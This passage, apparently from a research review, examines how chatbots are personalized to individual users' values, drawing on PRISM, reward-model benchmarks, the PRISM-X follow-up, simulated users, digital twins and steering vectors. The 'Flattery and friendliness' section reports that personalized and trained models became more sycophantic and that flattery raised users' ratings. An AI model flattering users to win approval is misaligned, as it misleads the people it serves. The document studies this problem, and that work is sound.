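As with written value profiles, several explanations can fit the same choices, whichever method a developer uses. Suppose Maria has made these three.

| Maria's question | Response she chose | Response she rejected |
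|---|---|---|
| Her granddaughter, who is 19, wants a tattoo | Short and warm, and leaves the decision to her granddaughter | Long and matter-of-fact, with ways to talk her out of it |
| A widowed friend plans to remarry after three months | Short and warm, and suggests trusting her friend's judgment | Long and matter-of-fact, and urges Maria to warn her |
| Her son wants to leave a secure job | Short and warm, and suggests asking what he hopes to do | Long and matter-of-fact, with arguments for making him stay |

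Maria may like short answers, warmth, or respect for other people's autonomy. Say a reward model has one component for each, and every response she chose scores 1 point higher than its rival on all three. The difference in reward is then

w₁ + w₂ + w₃ = 1

whatever her weights are, since they always add up to 1. Every possible set of weights gives each of her choices a probability of 73%. Fifty more choices of the same sort would not help.

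The explanations lead to different predictions when Maria asks about the care home. One response is long and matter-of-fact and starts from what her father wants. The other is short and warm and tells her to move him now. The model gives the first response a 73% chance of being her choice if all her weight is on autonomy, and a 27% chance if it is all on brevity or all on warmth. An even mix gives 42%, so a developer who doesn't pick an explanation would predict the second response, which is wrong if Maria cares about autonomy.

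Ryan and colleagues call this preference attribution and note that it is hard to solve without further feedback. PRISM has some of that feedback because participants rated their reasons after each conversation, but ordinary chatbot records rarely include any. A chatbot could also offer Maria two responses of the same length and warmth that differ only in who makes the decision.

Yu, Xing and Xue (2026), in *EXACT*, argue that a single profile can mislead a model because people want different things in different contexts. Their method describes each of a user's past choices with attributes from a fixed list, such as "concise" or "empathetic". When she sends a new message, it finds her most similar past message and uses the attributes from the choice she made then.

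In one of their examples, a user preferred numbered steps for cooking lasagne but flowing prose for last-minute exam tips. The rejected lasagne response gave no recipe and said only that there were many good ones, so the user may have chosen the steps because they answered the question, not because the user's taste in format had changed. Yu and colleagues' method could easily record this choice as a preference for structured responses and apply it to the next question about cooking.

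### What examples add to a shared reward model

To test personalization, Ryan and colleagues built PersonalRewardBench from the choices of 723 PRISM participants and 131 users of Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare anonymous models. They kept only messages for which users could plausibly want different responses, and pairs of responses on which five automated judges disagreed, so the test is harder than everyday use. The table shows the percentage of PRISM choices that Llama models of three sizes predicted correctly. Random guessing would be correct 50% of the time.

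| What the model used | 3B | 8B | 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing about the user | 51.7 | 52.8 | 54.4 |
| Demographic description | 55.0 | 54.1 | 53.9 |
| Inferred persona | 51.1 | 53.7 | 53.8 |
| Selected examples | 51.7 | 54.9 | 57.8 |
| Persona and examples | 51.5 | 53.3 | 57.0 |
| Shared reward model | 61.7 | 64.3 | 63.5 |
| Shared reward model and persona | 61.5 | 63.1 | 64.0 |

The margins of error are about 1.3 points in the first five rows and 1.7 in the last two. With the largest model, examples improved accuracy by 3.4 points, while demographics and personas didn't help. Ryan and colleagues conclude that a user's past interactions are more useful than demographics. That holds for the 70B model, but the 3B model did best with demographics, perhaps because it was too weak to find a pattern in the examples.

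The shared reward model did much better than any of these prompts. Training on thousands of PRISM choices taught it what participants generally liked, which improved the 70B model's result by about nine points. Adding a persona changed the result by only half a point, well within the margin of error.

The personas were also rather generic, and much of Maria's would probably describe a stranger equally well. Ryan and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini compare each persona with what the participant had written about how a chatbot should behave. Personas from the 70B model matched their own user's statement 56% of the time and a random participant's 46 to 47% of the time.

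Newer methods have made small gains. In *One Adapts to Any*, Cai, Li and colleagues (2026) compared methods on 1,287 PRISM participants. A shared reward model predicted 64.4% of choices and LoRe 63.0%. Several other personalized methods did about as well as the shared model or worse. Their own method learns starting weights that one small adjustment can fit to a new user. It reached 64.9%, half a point above the shared model. A version built on a newer pretrained reward model reached 65.3%, but comparing that with the shared model isn't fair because the shared model wasn't built on the newer one.

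Cai and colleagues also looked at the users each method served worst. Even their own method was right only about 38% of the time for the worst-served tenth of PRISM participants, worse than a coin toss. They attribute this to unusual preferences, but chance could explain much of it. If a method had a 65% chance of predicting each choice correctly for every user, and each user had 15 independent test choices, accuracy for the worst-served tenth would still average about 43%.

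Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *P-GenRM*, report a larger improvement. Their model reads some of the user's past choices, writes a persona and a list of scoring criteria for the current question, and then scores the responses. On the PRISM part of PersonalRewardBench, the 8B version reached 65.3%, compared with 63.3% for a shared reward model. Averaging many attempts, some based on similar users, raised this to 68.1%. The model also reasons at length before it scores a response, which the shared reward model doesn't do, so some of the two-point gain may come from the reasoning rather than from information about the user.

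In a smaller experiment on 15% of the data, Zhang and colleagues gave OpenAI's o3 different parts of PRISM's survey.

| What o3 received | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Nothing about the user | 62.4% |
| The user's description of their values | 63.2% |
| Demographic description | 63.3% |
| The user's instructions for a chatbot | 64.2% |
| Persona inferred from past choices | 64.0% |
| Persona, instructions and ratings of qualities | 66.2% |

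People's own accounts of their values helped o3 predict their choices no more than their demographics did. Instructions for a chatbot helped slightly more, perhaps because they address the kind of choice o3 had to predict. Zhang and colleagues give no margins of error for these figures, and most of the differences are too small to rely on.

### Too few examples, or too little to find

The usual explanation for such small gains is that PRISM has too few examples per person. The median in PersonalRewardBench is 22 comparisons from five conversations, and even this overstates the evidence, because four ratings in one turn produce six comparisons on the same subject. Even if Maria picked the warmer response in 14 of 20 independent comparisons, her long-run rate could plausibly be anywhere from 48% to 85%, so she might have no preference for warmth.

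Eldagla, Rane and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity*, tested whether scarcity is the whole explanation. They start from LoRe's weighted mix but split each user's weights in two:

w_u = w̄ + δ_u

All users share w̄, and the personal part, δ_u, is how far user u departs from it. Setting every δ_u to zero leaves a shared reward model, so the resulting drop in accuracy measures how much the personal part contributed.

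On Community Alignment, removing the personal part changed accuracy by 0.07 percentage points, well within the random variation between runs. Those tests used 200 people with a median of 225 comparisons each, about ten times as many per person as in PRISM. Restricting the test to people with at least 250 comparisons made no difference. Fitting δ_u to new users did not improve accuracy either. It was 65.4% with five examples and 66.1% with 50, compared with 66.6% for the shared part alone. On PRISM too, a reward fitted to one user predicted that user's choices no better than one fitted to someone else.

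A null result could mean that the method is poor, so Eldagla and colleagues also tested it on preferences they had planted. They first invented 60 users with known and often opposite tastes. A user's own reward predicted that user's choices 40 percentage points more accurately than another user's reward did. They then altered the PRISM data so that half of the users liked a certain quality and half disliked it. With only 15 comparisons per user, accuracy rose from 54% to 83%. About 20 comparisons are therefore enough to detect a strong, simple preference, and real PRISM users don't seem to have strong preferences of the kind this method can detect.

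People in PRISM may still want different things. Eldagla and colleagues acknowledge that their method could miss weaker preferences or ones that take a different form. The method describes every response using the internal numbers of one 8-billion-parameter reward model, which may not represent the qualities on which people differ. It also adds up fixed likes and dislikes, so it would miss someone who wants a warm response when she asks about her father and a blunt one when she asks about her taxes. Some of the variation in ratings is also inconsistency, since few people would put the slider in the same place if they rated the same response twice.

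The same researchers found that an error had inflated LoRe's published accuracy. The released code stored each chosen response as plain text but each rejected one as a programming list, with brackets and quotation marks, so a model could identify the user's choice from the punctuation alone. Correcting this reduced accuracy from about 98% to about 59%. Bose and colleagues' idea of mixing shared components may still be useful, but the inflated results can't support it.

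### Avoiding stereotypes, and bringing them back

Preference examples have an advantage over labels because they can distinguish people with the same demographics. If two retired Catholic nurses in Texas choose different responses, LoRe can give them different weights without any information about their occupation or religion. Maria's choice about her grandson counts as evidence about her, whatever other people with her demographics would have chosen.

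This advantage is smallest when she is new, because the system has to fill the gaps in her record with other people's choices. Zhang and colleagues' system does this explicitly. It groups PRISM users' inferred preferences around 50 prototypes, or typical patterns, and assigns a new user to the nearest one. It then finds the most similar users in that group and scores responses partly as they would.

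Supplementing a user's own history with a few similar users seems to help. Averaging eight attempts based on the user's own history gave 65.8% accuracy, and adding four based on similar users raised this to 67.5%. But with eight similar users and nothing from the user's own history, accuracy fell to 57.7%, below the 63.3% for a shared reward model, which doesn't distinguish between users. Adding too many similar users also lowered accuracy, from 66.7% to 64.6% when 16 were added to 16 attempts based on the user's own history.

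Suppose Maria's first recorded choices are the one about her mother's ring and another about a reading for a family baptism. The nearest prototype might consist mostly of people who put tradition first, and the system would then predict that she wants to hear about a daughter's duty to her father. The system would be applying the same stereotype as it would with the label "Catholic", even though nobody gave it that label. The mistake would also be harder to notice, because Maria can't read a prototype.

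Shared components can limit a system in a similar way. LoRe's weights can't be negative, so it can represent a user only as a blend of tastes that the components already reward. With a single component, it can't describe someone who dislikes what others like. On Eldagla and colleagues' invented users, LoRe with one component predicted 51% of choices, while their method, which allows negative weights, predicted 89%. Adding components solves much of this problem, but only if enough people in the training data share the unusual taste for the system to learn a component for it.

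Examples can also reveal a user's demographic group when a model reads them as text. If Maria's past messages mention Mass, her grandchildren and her years on the ward, a model can infer most of her demographic description from them. Weeber and colleagues found that real conversation histories led models to treat some groups differently even when the groups were not explicitly labeled. Removing the personal details would reduce this risk but could remove the context that explains her choices.

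Zhang and colleagues checked whether their system neglects people in small groups. Its accuracy was 65.2% with prototypes weighted equally and 65.3% with comparisons weighted equally, so it was about as accurate for rare types of user as for common ones. But averages for each prototype don't show how well the system serves someone unlike the rest of her prototype. Researchers could test this by picking users whose later choices differ from those of their nearest neighbors and measuring how many examples the system needs before it predicts these users' choices correctly.

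## What PRISM participants preferred two years later

The PRISM studies described so far tested whether a system could predict which of two old responses a participant had preferred. A chatbot has to write new responses that the user likes, which is harder to test without asking the user. PRISM-X, a follow-up experiment published in May 2026, tested this by asking participants from the original study. In September 2025, about 22 months after Kirk and colleagues collected the original data, 530 of the 1,500 participants talked to models that researchers had personalized using their old answers.

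### Four models, tested blind

The returning participants came from 52 countries and resembled the original sample in age, gender and education. But people who returned after two years may be keener on chatbots than those who didn't. Each participant talked to four models without knowing which was which.

| Model | How it differed from the others |
|---|---|
| Generic | No extra training and no information about the user |
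| Pooled | Llama 3.1 8B, trained with DPO on the choices of PRISM participants in general |
| Embedding | The same model, trained with P-DPO, which adds an embedding for each user |
| Prompted | A Llama model with 8 or 70 billion parameters and a description of the user in its prompt |

The prompted model received either a list of demographic labels or the same list plus the participant's own instructions for a chatbot and a summary that GPT-4o had written from the participant's survey answers and past choices. PRISM-X therefore never tested a written description without demographics.

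The embeddings were also only partly specific to each user. This version of P-DPO builds them from ten clusters of users, so people who made similar choices share much of their embedding.

Each participant had four rounds of conversation: one about anything, one about emotional well-being, one about values and one about something controversial. In each round, they wrote an opening message, saw one response from each of four models and picked their favorite. They then had two minutes to talk to all four models. Afterwards they ranked the models, rated them from 0 to 100 and said how much they would pay for a hypothetical weekly subscription.

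### How much the individual information added

| Measure | Generic | Pooled | Embedding | Prompted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Favorite after one response | 22.0% | 28.5% | 31.8% | 17.7% |
| Rating, compared with the generic model | 0 | +4.3 | +5.8 | −3.6 |
| Weekly price, compared with the generic model | 0 | +$0.33 | +$0.43 | −$0.22 |

Both trained models did better than the generic one, including in conversations about emotional well-being, which PRISM had not covered. Li and colleagues, who developed P-DPO, had reported that it outperformed both prompting and training without personalization. PRISM-X found the same order, but participants rated the embedding model only 1.46 points out of 100 higher than the pooled model, which was trained without personalization. Pooled training alone produced about three quarters of the improvement. In the final rankings, the embedding model beat the pooled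 model about 51% of the time, and the difference in how often each came first was not statistically significant.

Even the 1.46-point deficit depends on how the researchers handled technical faults. About 7% of conversations contained an error message instead of a response, and the pooled model had the most errors. Without a correction for these errors, its deficit would have been 4.0 points. Among participants who never saw an error, it was 0.4 points.

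The small margin doesn't prove that everyone wants the same thing. The pooled model was trained partly on these participants' choices, so it may already have suited them unusually well, especially if they returned to the topics they had raised in 2023. The embeddings also came from only a few old conversations per person.

*Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (2026), another study of PRISM, found that people differed consistently in how they weighted features of a response. But estimates of one person's weights from a short history did not reproduce well, and personal information improved predictions only slightly on average. More data per person might therefore help, although Eldagla and colleagues found no benefit even with about ten times as many comparisons as PRISM has.

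Participants also judged which models felt personalized to them, and they usually named the one they liked best. After the first response, the two choices matched in 79.4% of rounds. The pooled model felt more personalized than the prompted model, even though only the prompted model had information about the participant. Asking users whether a chatbot feels personalized is therefore a poor way to test a specification.

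### Why the prompted models did badly

The average rating was 52 for models with a demographic prompt, 59 for those with the longer summary prompt and 65 for the embedding model. The demographic prompt took up about 175 tokens (words or pieces of words), the summary prompt about 581, and the embedding the space of ten. These figures don't by themselves establish a ranking of the three kinds of specification, with labels last.

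When the researchers adjusted for model size, errors and how generously each participant rated, demographic prompts scored only 0.9 points below summaries, well within the margin of error. Model size made a bigger difference, with participants rating the 70-billion-parameter model 6 points lower than the 8-billion-parameter one. A larger model ought to be better at using a description, so something other than the description was probably affecting the ratings.

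Length was certainly part of it. All four models had instructions to write about 50 words, but their opening responses averaged 262 characters for the prompted models, 306 for the generic model and 355 for the two trained ones. Each additional 100 characters multiplied the odds that a participant would choose a response by about 1.57. The prompted models' responses were 44 characters shorter than the generic model's, which by itself would reduce their odds to

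1.57^(−0.44) ≈ 0.82

times the generic model's. The actual figure was 0.80, so length could account for nearly the whole penalty. The researchers' own adjustment for length gave a similar result.

| Model | Odds of being the first favorite, relative to the generic model | After adjusting for length |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled | 1.31 | 1.02 |
| Embedding | 1.46 | 1.14 |
| Prompted | 0.80 | 0.98 |

The embedding model kept an advantage over the generic model after this adjustment, and the researchers suggest that individual information has benefits beyond producing longer text. The pooled model is a better comparison for that claim because it had the same training without the embeddings, and here the evidence is mixed. The embedding model kept a lead in first impressions, but after the full conversations the adjusted odds of ranking first were 1.19 for both. Its lead in ratings shrank to about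 0.7 points.

Adjusting for length can also overcorrect, because a participant may prefer a longer response for a useful detail that the shorter one omits.

The more basic problem is that the prompted and embedding models differed in both specification and channel. The embedding model had learned from training what PRISM participants generally liked, as well as something about the individual, while the prompted model had only the description. To measure how much the description helped, researchers would have to add it to the pooled model's prompt and see whether people liked the responses more, which PRISM-X didn't do.

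The researchers also caution that they used small open models and did not try to optimize the prompts. Current commercial chatbots are far more capable and may make much better use of a paragraph about the user. The result therefore gives Maria no reason to delete her custom instructions, though it does show that pasting demographic labels or a summary into a small model may not help.

### Flattery and friendliness

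The researchers had GPT-5.4 rate the responses from 1 to 10 on four traits. Sycophancy meant flattering the user or agreeing too readily. Relationship-seeking meant acting like a friend, for example by claiming to share the user's experiences. Specificity meant giving concrete details that fit the user's situation, and opinionatedness meant taking a clear position.

The table compares the two trained models with the two untrained ones. For each trait, it also shows how much a participant's rating differed with one extra point, holding the other traits and length constant.

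| Trait | Change with training | Effect of one point on the participant's rating |
|---|---|---|
| Specificity | +0.46 | +4.9 |
| Sycophancy | +0.50 | +2.3 |
| Relationship-seeking | +0.63 | +1.1 |
| Opinionatedness | −0.11 | None detected |

Multiplying the two columns gives a rough estimate of how much each trait contributed to the trained models' popularity: 2.2 points for specificity, 1.1 for sycophancy and 0.7 for relationship-seeking. These figures are correlations, so they can't establish what caused the higher ratings. If they are about right, most of the benefit came from more useful responses, but a substantial minority came from more flattering or friendly ones.

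The absolute level of sycophancy was modest, averaging about 3 out of 10 even for the embedding model, but it tended to build up during a conversation. When a participant was more agreeable, the model's next response was more sycophantic, and a more sycophantic response was followed by a more agreeable message. The trend was slight over a two-minute conversation. It might differ over months of daily use, which PRISM-X did not measure.

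Pooled training increased these traits too, so the problem doesn't come only from tailoring a model to an individual. Avoiding training doesn't solve it either. *Evaluating the Hidden Costs of Personalization in Large Language Models* (2026) tested 13 models and found that personalization consistently made them more sycophantic, with user profiles as the main cause. Personalization could also lower accuracy and narrow the range of responses. Having a model review its own answer removed superficial mentions of the profile, but the deeper problems remained.

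### What people still wanted, and what they would accept

PRISM-X showed participants the chatbot instructions they had written in 2023, and 92% agreed that these still reflected their preferences. When invited to edit them, 46.8% made some change, usually a small one. Most participants' instructions therefore changed little, even though the share who used a chatbot daily had risen from 5.3% to 32.3%.

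The researchers also sorted the preferences in the instructions into 20 themes. Only the preference for personalized guidance became significantly more common, rising from 42.2% to 49.8% of participants.

This is encouraging for written specifications, but the test was easy to pass. People who see their own words may agree with them to be consistent, and few would withdraw a request for a chatbot to be honest and polite. Asking participants to write new instructions before showing them the old ones would be a stricter test. The instructions were also about how a chatbot should behave, so Maria could keep the same ones for years while her views on duty to her father changed completely.

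Participants then rated six ways of personalizing a chatbot on usefulness, comfort and how much control they would keep. The table combines the three ratings into a score from 0 to 100.

| Source of the chatbot's information | Acceptability |
|---|---|
| Instructions written by the user | 76 |
| The user's ratings of responses | 73 |
| Full chat history | 64 |
| Demographics | 61 |
| Psychological characteristics | 50 |
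| Physical reactions, recorded by a camera | 36 |

The researchers classed the first two as active methods, because they depend on the user's explicit judgments, and the other four as passive. Active methods averaged 74.2 and passive ones 52.5. Part of that gap comes from the camera, without which the passive average is about 58. People were clearly less happy about a chatbot that used their demographics than about one that followed their instructions, but many would still accept it.

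Chat history received the most mixed ratings. Participants gave it 71 for usefulness, close to the 77 they gave their own instructions, but only 58 for control. A chatbot that infers Maria's values from her old conversations may therefore help her but also make her uneasy. Letting her see and correct the inferred profile would make this passive method partly active, though the survey didn't cover that option.

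The survey didn't ask about value questionnaires either. Its "psychological characteristics" were things like mood, personality and mental health, and the description didn't say that the user would supply them. People might feel differently about a questionnaire they had chosen to fill in.

### Simulated users

Recruiting 530 people from around the world a second time is slow and expensive, which is why many researchers test personalization on simulated users instead. The PRISM-X researchers had GPT-4o play each participant, based on the participant's demographics, the description they wrote of their values and the instructions they wrote for a chatbot. They then checked whether the simulated users ranked the four models as the real people had.

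They did this in two ways. In one, the simulated user read the participant's real conversations and ranked the models. In the other, it held its own conversations with the models first. The researchers measured agreement with Kendall's τ:

τ = (C − D) / 6

Four models form six pairs. C is the number of pairs that both rankings put in the same order, and D is the number they put in opposite orders. Identical rankings score 1, reversed rankings score −1, and random guessing scores 0 on average.

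People aren't perfectly consistent, so a τ of 1 is unattainable. To estimate a more realistic ceiling, the researchers compared each participant's ranking with the order implied by that participant's ratings in the same round.

| Source of the ranking | Average τ | Correct favorite |
|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 0 | 25% |
| Simulated user, after its own conversations | 0.11 | 32.3% |
| Simulated user, after reading the real conversations | 0.22 | 40.1% |
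| The participant's own ratings | 0.57 | 68.8% |

Across the whole population, the simulation's estimates of the four models' popularity correlated at 0.98 or 0.99 with the real figures. But a high correlation is easy to get with only four models when one is clearly unpopular and two are well liked. The simulated users who read the real conversations also ranked the pooled model above the embedding model, whereas participants preferred the embedding model, so the simulated users were wrong about whether individual information helped.

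Results can be good for a population but poor for individuals because people share many preferences. A program that ignored the profiles and gave every participant the same ranking (embedding, pooled, generic, prompted) would achieve a τ of about 0.18, judging by how often real participants preferred each model to each of the others. The simulated users who held their own conversations scored lower than this. Those who read the real conversations scored slightly higher, but they could see how the participant had reacted to each model, so the profile may have contributed little to the improvement.

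Other recent studies found the same weakness with different tasks. *PERSONAJUDGE* (2026) had models imitate individual raters based on examples of their past judgments. The imitations were much more accurate than chance, but not significantly better than always predicting the rater's most common answer. In *Language Models Don't Know What You Want* (2026), four models predicted whether real users would be satisfied with personalized research reports, and did no better than always predicting the most common answer.

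Some of the error in PRISM-X came from the simulator, not the description. Simulated users strongly favored whichever model appeared first. Those who held their own conversations ranked the first model best 44.9% of the time and the last model 7.2% of the time, while real people had only a slight preference for the last. The researchers randomized the order, so this bias didn't favor any one model on average, but it still made predictions about individuals less accurate. GPT-4o is also an old model, and the researchers note that newer simulators use much better methods than a simple prompt.

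The simulated conversations also differed from real ones. Simulated users wrote more polished messages, agreed with the models far more often and tended to repeat their profiles. They often discussed subjects such as remote work and universal basic income, while real participants also brought up abortion, immigration and recent news. Starting the simulation with a participant's real opening message did not make its rankings noticeably more accurate.

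In response, the models were more sycophantic overall with simulated users than with real ones. But within a conversation, the model became less flattering as the simulated user became more flattering, the reverse of the pattern with real users. Anyone relying on these simulations would have missed how real users and models encouraged each other.

These results are a particular problem for studies that compare specifications, because the simulated user is also made from a specification. Researchers might simulate Maria from her demographic labels, then test whether a chatbot does better when it has the same labels. The simulated Maria might well want advice about a daughter's traditional duties, and a chatbot that stereotyped her would then get a high score. The test would not include her real belief that her father should run his own life. Adding her written statement to the simulation would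 help, but it would also favor any chatbot that received the same statement, whether or not the statement described her accurately.

Simulated users can still be useful for finding bugs or rejecting a method that nearly everyone dislikes, but the differences between good specifications are much smaller. In PRISM-X, a model with individual information and one without it differed by one or two points, and the simulation didn't reliably show which scored higher.

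## Whether a specification carries over to new questions and conversations

Suppose a chatbot's only information about Maria is what she thought about her grandson, her knee and her mother's ring. When she asks about the care home, the subject is new, and the chatbot has to write its own response because she isn't choosing between two. She may also send a dozen messages about it, and sound different by the last one. Researchers usually test these changes separately, and the table lists the tests roughly from easiest to hardest.

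| What changes | Example of a test |
|---|---|
| The question | Use some of a person's survey answers to predict their other answers in the same survey |
| The questionnaire and the people | Develop a system on one survey, then use it on a different survey that other people answered |
| The format | Have the model write an opinion in its own words, and check whether the person holds it |
| The length | Check whether the tenth response in a conversation still fits the values specified at the start |

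Most of the evidence concerns the first row. The tests of DVMap on new countries and new values all used data from one survey. PRISM-X added a new subject, emotional well-being, but its conversations lasted only two minutes.

### Checking that the person matters

As in Jiang and colleagues' experiment, a system can do well on these tests just by giving everyone the popular answers. Two controls check for this. The population control replaces the user's description with the average of all users' descriptions, and the shuffled-user control replaces it with a randomly chosen stranger's. For Maria, the gains are

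population gain = accuracy with her own description − accuracy with the average description

shuffled-user gain = accuracy with her own description − accuracy with a stranger's description

The population gain measures how much Maria's description improves the model's predictions of her answers over predictions based on what people generally think. The shuffled-user gain is often larger, because a stranger's description can make the predictions worse. If the model receives the profile of a man who thinks safety always comes first, it may get Maria's answer wrong when it would have been right with no profile. A large shuffled-user gain therefore shows that the description affects the model's predictions, but the population gain is a better estimate of how much Maria would benefit from supplying one.

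### Two-hour interviews

*AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024) reports the best-known success in predicting individuals. An AI voice interviewer talked to 1,052 American adults for about two hours each about their life stories and views on society. The participants also filled in the General Social Survey, a long-running US poll, and repeated it two weeks later. A model then answered the survey as each participant, without seeing that person's answers to the questions it was predicting. The researchers first used GPT-4o and later repeated the work with Claude Opus 5.5, which produced the figures in the table.

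| What the model received | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Demographic description | 60.4% |
| A short paragraph the person wrote about themselves | 59.7% |
| Interview | 69.4% |
| The person's answers to other survey questions | 69.3% |
| Interview and survey answers | 72.8% |
| *For comparison: the most common answer, for everyone* | 59.3% |
| *For comparison: the same person two weeks later* | 79.5% |

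Demographics and short self-descriptions did barely better than giving everyone the most common answer, while interviews added nine percentage points. The gain was about as large with GPT-4o (65.6% against 56.2%), so it doesn't depend on a very recent model. It also doesn't require the full two-hour interview, since accuracy was still 67.1% with a random 80% of each transcript removed.

Park and colleagues also trained a smaller model, Qwen3.5-27B, on other participants' answers to the same questions. It scored 62.2% with demographics and 75.2% with interviews and survey answers. The model received both kinds of information in the same way, so the difference is unusually clean evidence that the interviews and survey answers contained more information about the person.

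Some of that information concerned facts more than values. The researchers had removed 27 survey questions that overlapped with the interview, but the transcripts still stated the answer to about one question in ten and contained evidence for inferring it for about four in ten. For example, if a participant mentions being a full-time student, the model can legitimately infer that she has no supervisor at work, but this provides little information about what she cares about.

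The richer descriptions also reduced stereotyping. Simulations based on the short paragraphs agreed more often with a purely demographic prediction than with the person, by 15.6 points, while those based on interviews and survey answers agreed more often with the person, by 3.6 points.

The gain disappeared when participants played games for real money, such as deciding how much to share with a stranger. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average error was 0.27 with demographics, 0.29 with interviews and survey answers, and 0.28 when everyone was predicted to make the average choice. Park and colleagues suggest that interviews capture the values people express but may not capture how people act on them when something is at stake. Three of the researchers have since founded a company that sells simulations of people, though they designed the study and collected the data earlier.

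### Digital twins

In this research, a digital twin is a model that receives a large record about one person and answers as that person. *Twin-2K-500* (2025) introduced a public dataset of over 2,000 Americans who each answered more than 500 questions. Its twins reached 71.7% accuracy on held-out questions, about 88% of people's accuracy in reproducing their own answers. Summaries, different file formats and fine-tuning all gave similar results.

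In *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) then gave the same twins a harder test. They invited the participants back for 19 new studies on subjects such as hiring algorithms, privacy and luxury goods, and compared each person with their twin on 164 outcomes. Accuracy here is 1 minus the average error, measured as a share of the answer scale. The correlation shows whether people who gave higher answers to a question also had twins who did.

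| What the model received | Accuracy | Correlation across people |
|---|---|---|
| No model, random answers | 0.629 | 0.00 |
| Nothing about the person | 0.734 | 0.08 |
| 14 demographic attributes | 0.746 | 0.15 |
| Answers to over 500 questions | 0.748 | 0.20 |

Adding hundreds of answers to demographics therefore produced no detectable gain in accuracy, though it improved the correlation. Peng and colleagues explain how both can be true. Suppose two people with similar demographics answer 2 and 4 on a seven-point scale. Twins based on demographics might both answer 3, and twins based on the full record might answer 3 and 5. Every twin is off by one point, but only the second pair preserves the order of the two people's answers.

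They also argue that the full twins relied on stereotypes, because their answers were closer to those of the demographic twins (an average distance of 0.13) than to those of the real people (0.25). This is weaker evidence than it looks, because two cautious predictions that share some information will usually be closer to each other than to a real answer, which also reflects factors neither prediction could account for.

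The results don't depend on one model. Peng and colleagues tried GPT-5, DeepSeek and Gemini 3 Pro, and none did better overall than GPT-4.1. A summary a tenth as long as the full record did about as well.

### Why rich descriptions helped in one case and not the other

Ahn, Mao and Lee (2026), in *Item-Mean Surrogates*, reanalyzed the twins' predictions. They start by splitting each answer in two:

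answer = average answer to the question + the person's deviation from it

A model can be quite accurate by predicting only the average answer, since most people aren't far from it. On the data from the 19 studies, giving everyone the average of other people's answers scored 76.9 out of 100, while the best twins scored 75.8. On the original *Twin-2K-500* test, the averages reached 92.6% of people's own consistency, and the twins reached 89.0%. The twins' early success was therefore no evidence that they captured anything specific to individuals.

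Predicting the deviations is a stricter test. In the 19 studies, a model with no information about the person explained 0.10% of the variation in these deviations, demographics raised this to 2.19%, and the full record raised it to 4.44%. In a shuffled-user control, Ahn and colleagues matched each person with someone else's twin, and the figure fell to at most 0.036%. So the twins did contain real information about the people they represented, but very little.

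People's inconsistency explains only part of the shortfall. In *Twin-2K-500*, participants answered some questions twice, about four weeks apart, and 61% of the variation in deviations was stable. Most of the stable part was specific to the question, so knowing that someone generally gives high or low answers can't capture it. The twins recovered about a tenth of this question-specific part. The person's earlier answer to the same question recovered 58%, but a chatbot won't have that answer for a question it has never asked.

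The choice of score can't fully reconcile the two sets of results, because the interview-based simulations beat the most common answer by ten points. A better explanation is how closely the description relates to the questions. In *Twin-2K-500*, the twins recovered 13.4 percentage points of the variation on questions about whether the person supported a policy and 0.4 points on the other questions, although both groups had similar amounts of stable variation to recover. The interviews covered family, work, religion and politics, which are also the main subjects of the General Social Survey. The twins' records consisted largely of personality tests, puzzles and economic choices, while the new studies covered quite different subjects. The failure on the money games also fits this explanation, since the participants and interviews were the same and only the task had changed.

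The baselines also differed. The twins' 14 demographic attributes included party, ideology and religious attendance, so the other answers had less to add. The models may also be poor at using a long record. An ordinary regression, fitted to the same records and to other people's answers to each question, explained 9.0% of the variation in deviations, while the best twins explained 4.4%. The regression had an advantage because the twins had no access to anyone's answers to the new questions, but its result shows that the records held information the models didn't extract.

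Training doesn't reliably solve the problem for new subjects. Ahn and colleagues examined a model trained on 170 social science experiments. It explained 7.6% of the variation in deviations in those experiments but only 0.7% in 40 others, less than the 1.8% that GPT-4o-mini explained without this training.

Other studies of twins also suggest that the source and amount of data matter less than one might expect. *Synthetic Personalities* (2026) found that twins built from an existing German household survey were about as accurate as twins built from purpose-made interviews. *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement* (2026) compared several ways of describing people and found that none was best across models.

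A chatbot would probably learn more about the care home from half an hour of conversation about Maria's family than from 500 answers about prices and logic puzzles.

### VISTA, from survey answers to a steering vector

If the right questions matter more than the number of questions, a system could learn which ones to ask. Xu, Adams and colleagues (2026), in *VISTA*, built one that does this and also changes how the answers reach the model. It works in three steps:

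1. One network reads the statements a user chose in a survey and condenses them into a user embedding of 32 numbers, with an estimate of how uncertain each number is. A small value model uses the embedding to predict the user's held-out answers, and training improves both together. To stop the network from ignoring the user, the researchers also create a mirror-image user who gave the opposite answers and push the two embeddings apart.
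2. Another network, called a hypernetwork, turns the embedding into a steering vector.
3. The system adds this vector to the activations of Llama-3-8B, a small model from 2024, at layer 10 while the model processes the question.

The last step is

h′ = h + Δᵤ

where h is the model's activations at that layer and Δᵤ is user u's steering vector. Every user's vector has the same length, so only its direction differs. The model's own weights never change, and a user who has answered 130 questions adds no more text to the prompt than one who has answered five.

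Xu and colleagues used three datasets:

- **World Values Survey.** The system received about 130 answers from each of 848 people in the US and UK and predicted about 86 others. The researchers had trained it on different people who took the same survey.
- **PrimeX.** From 18 answers about what the world is like in general, such as whether it is a safe place, the system predicted 858 Americans' opinions on medicine, science and risk.
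- **Food2D.** Simulated users with known tastes for spicy and vegetarian food chose between suggested meals. Their choices were partly random, so even perfect knowledge of their tastes would give only 66% accuracy.

The researchers compared VISTA with putting the same answers in the prompt. The table shows the percentage of correct predictions for each method and both controls. Contested questions are roughly those on which the less popular of two answers got at least 29%.

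| Test | VISTA, own answers | VISTA, average user | VISTA, stranger's answers | Prompt, own answers | Prompt, stranger's answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| World Values Survey | 64.9 | 63.3 | 62.6 | 62.3 | 60.4 |
| Its contested questions | 55.5 | 51.9 | 51.9 | 55.2 | 50.6 |
| PrimeX | 63.3 | 60.9 | 58.0 | 62.9 | 60.2 |
| Food2D | 61.4 | 50.4 | 49.4 | 51.9 | 49.4 |

VISTA beat the prompt by 2.61 points on the World Values Survey and by nearly 10 points on Food2D. The differences on PrimeX and the contested questions were 0.41 and 0.32 points, which Xu and colleagues count as ties.

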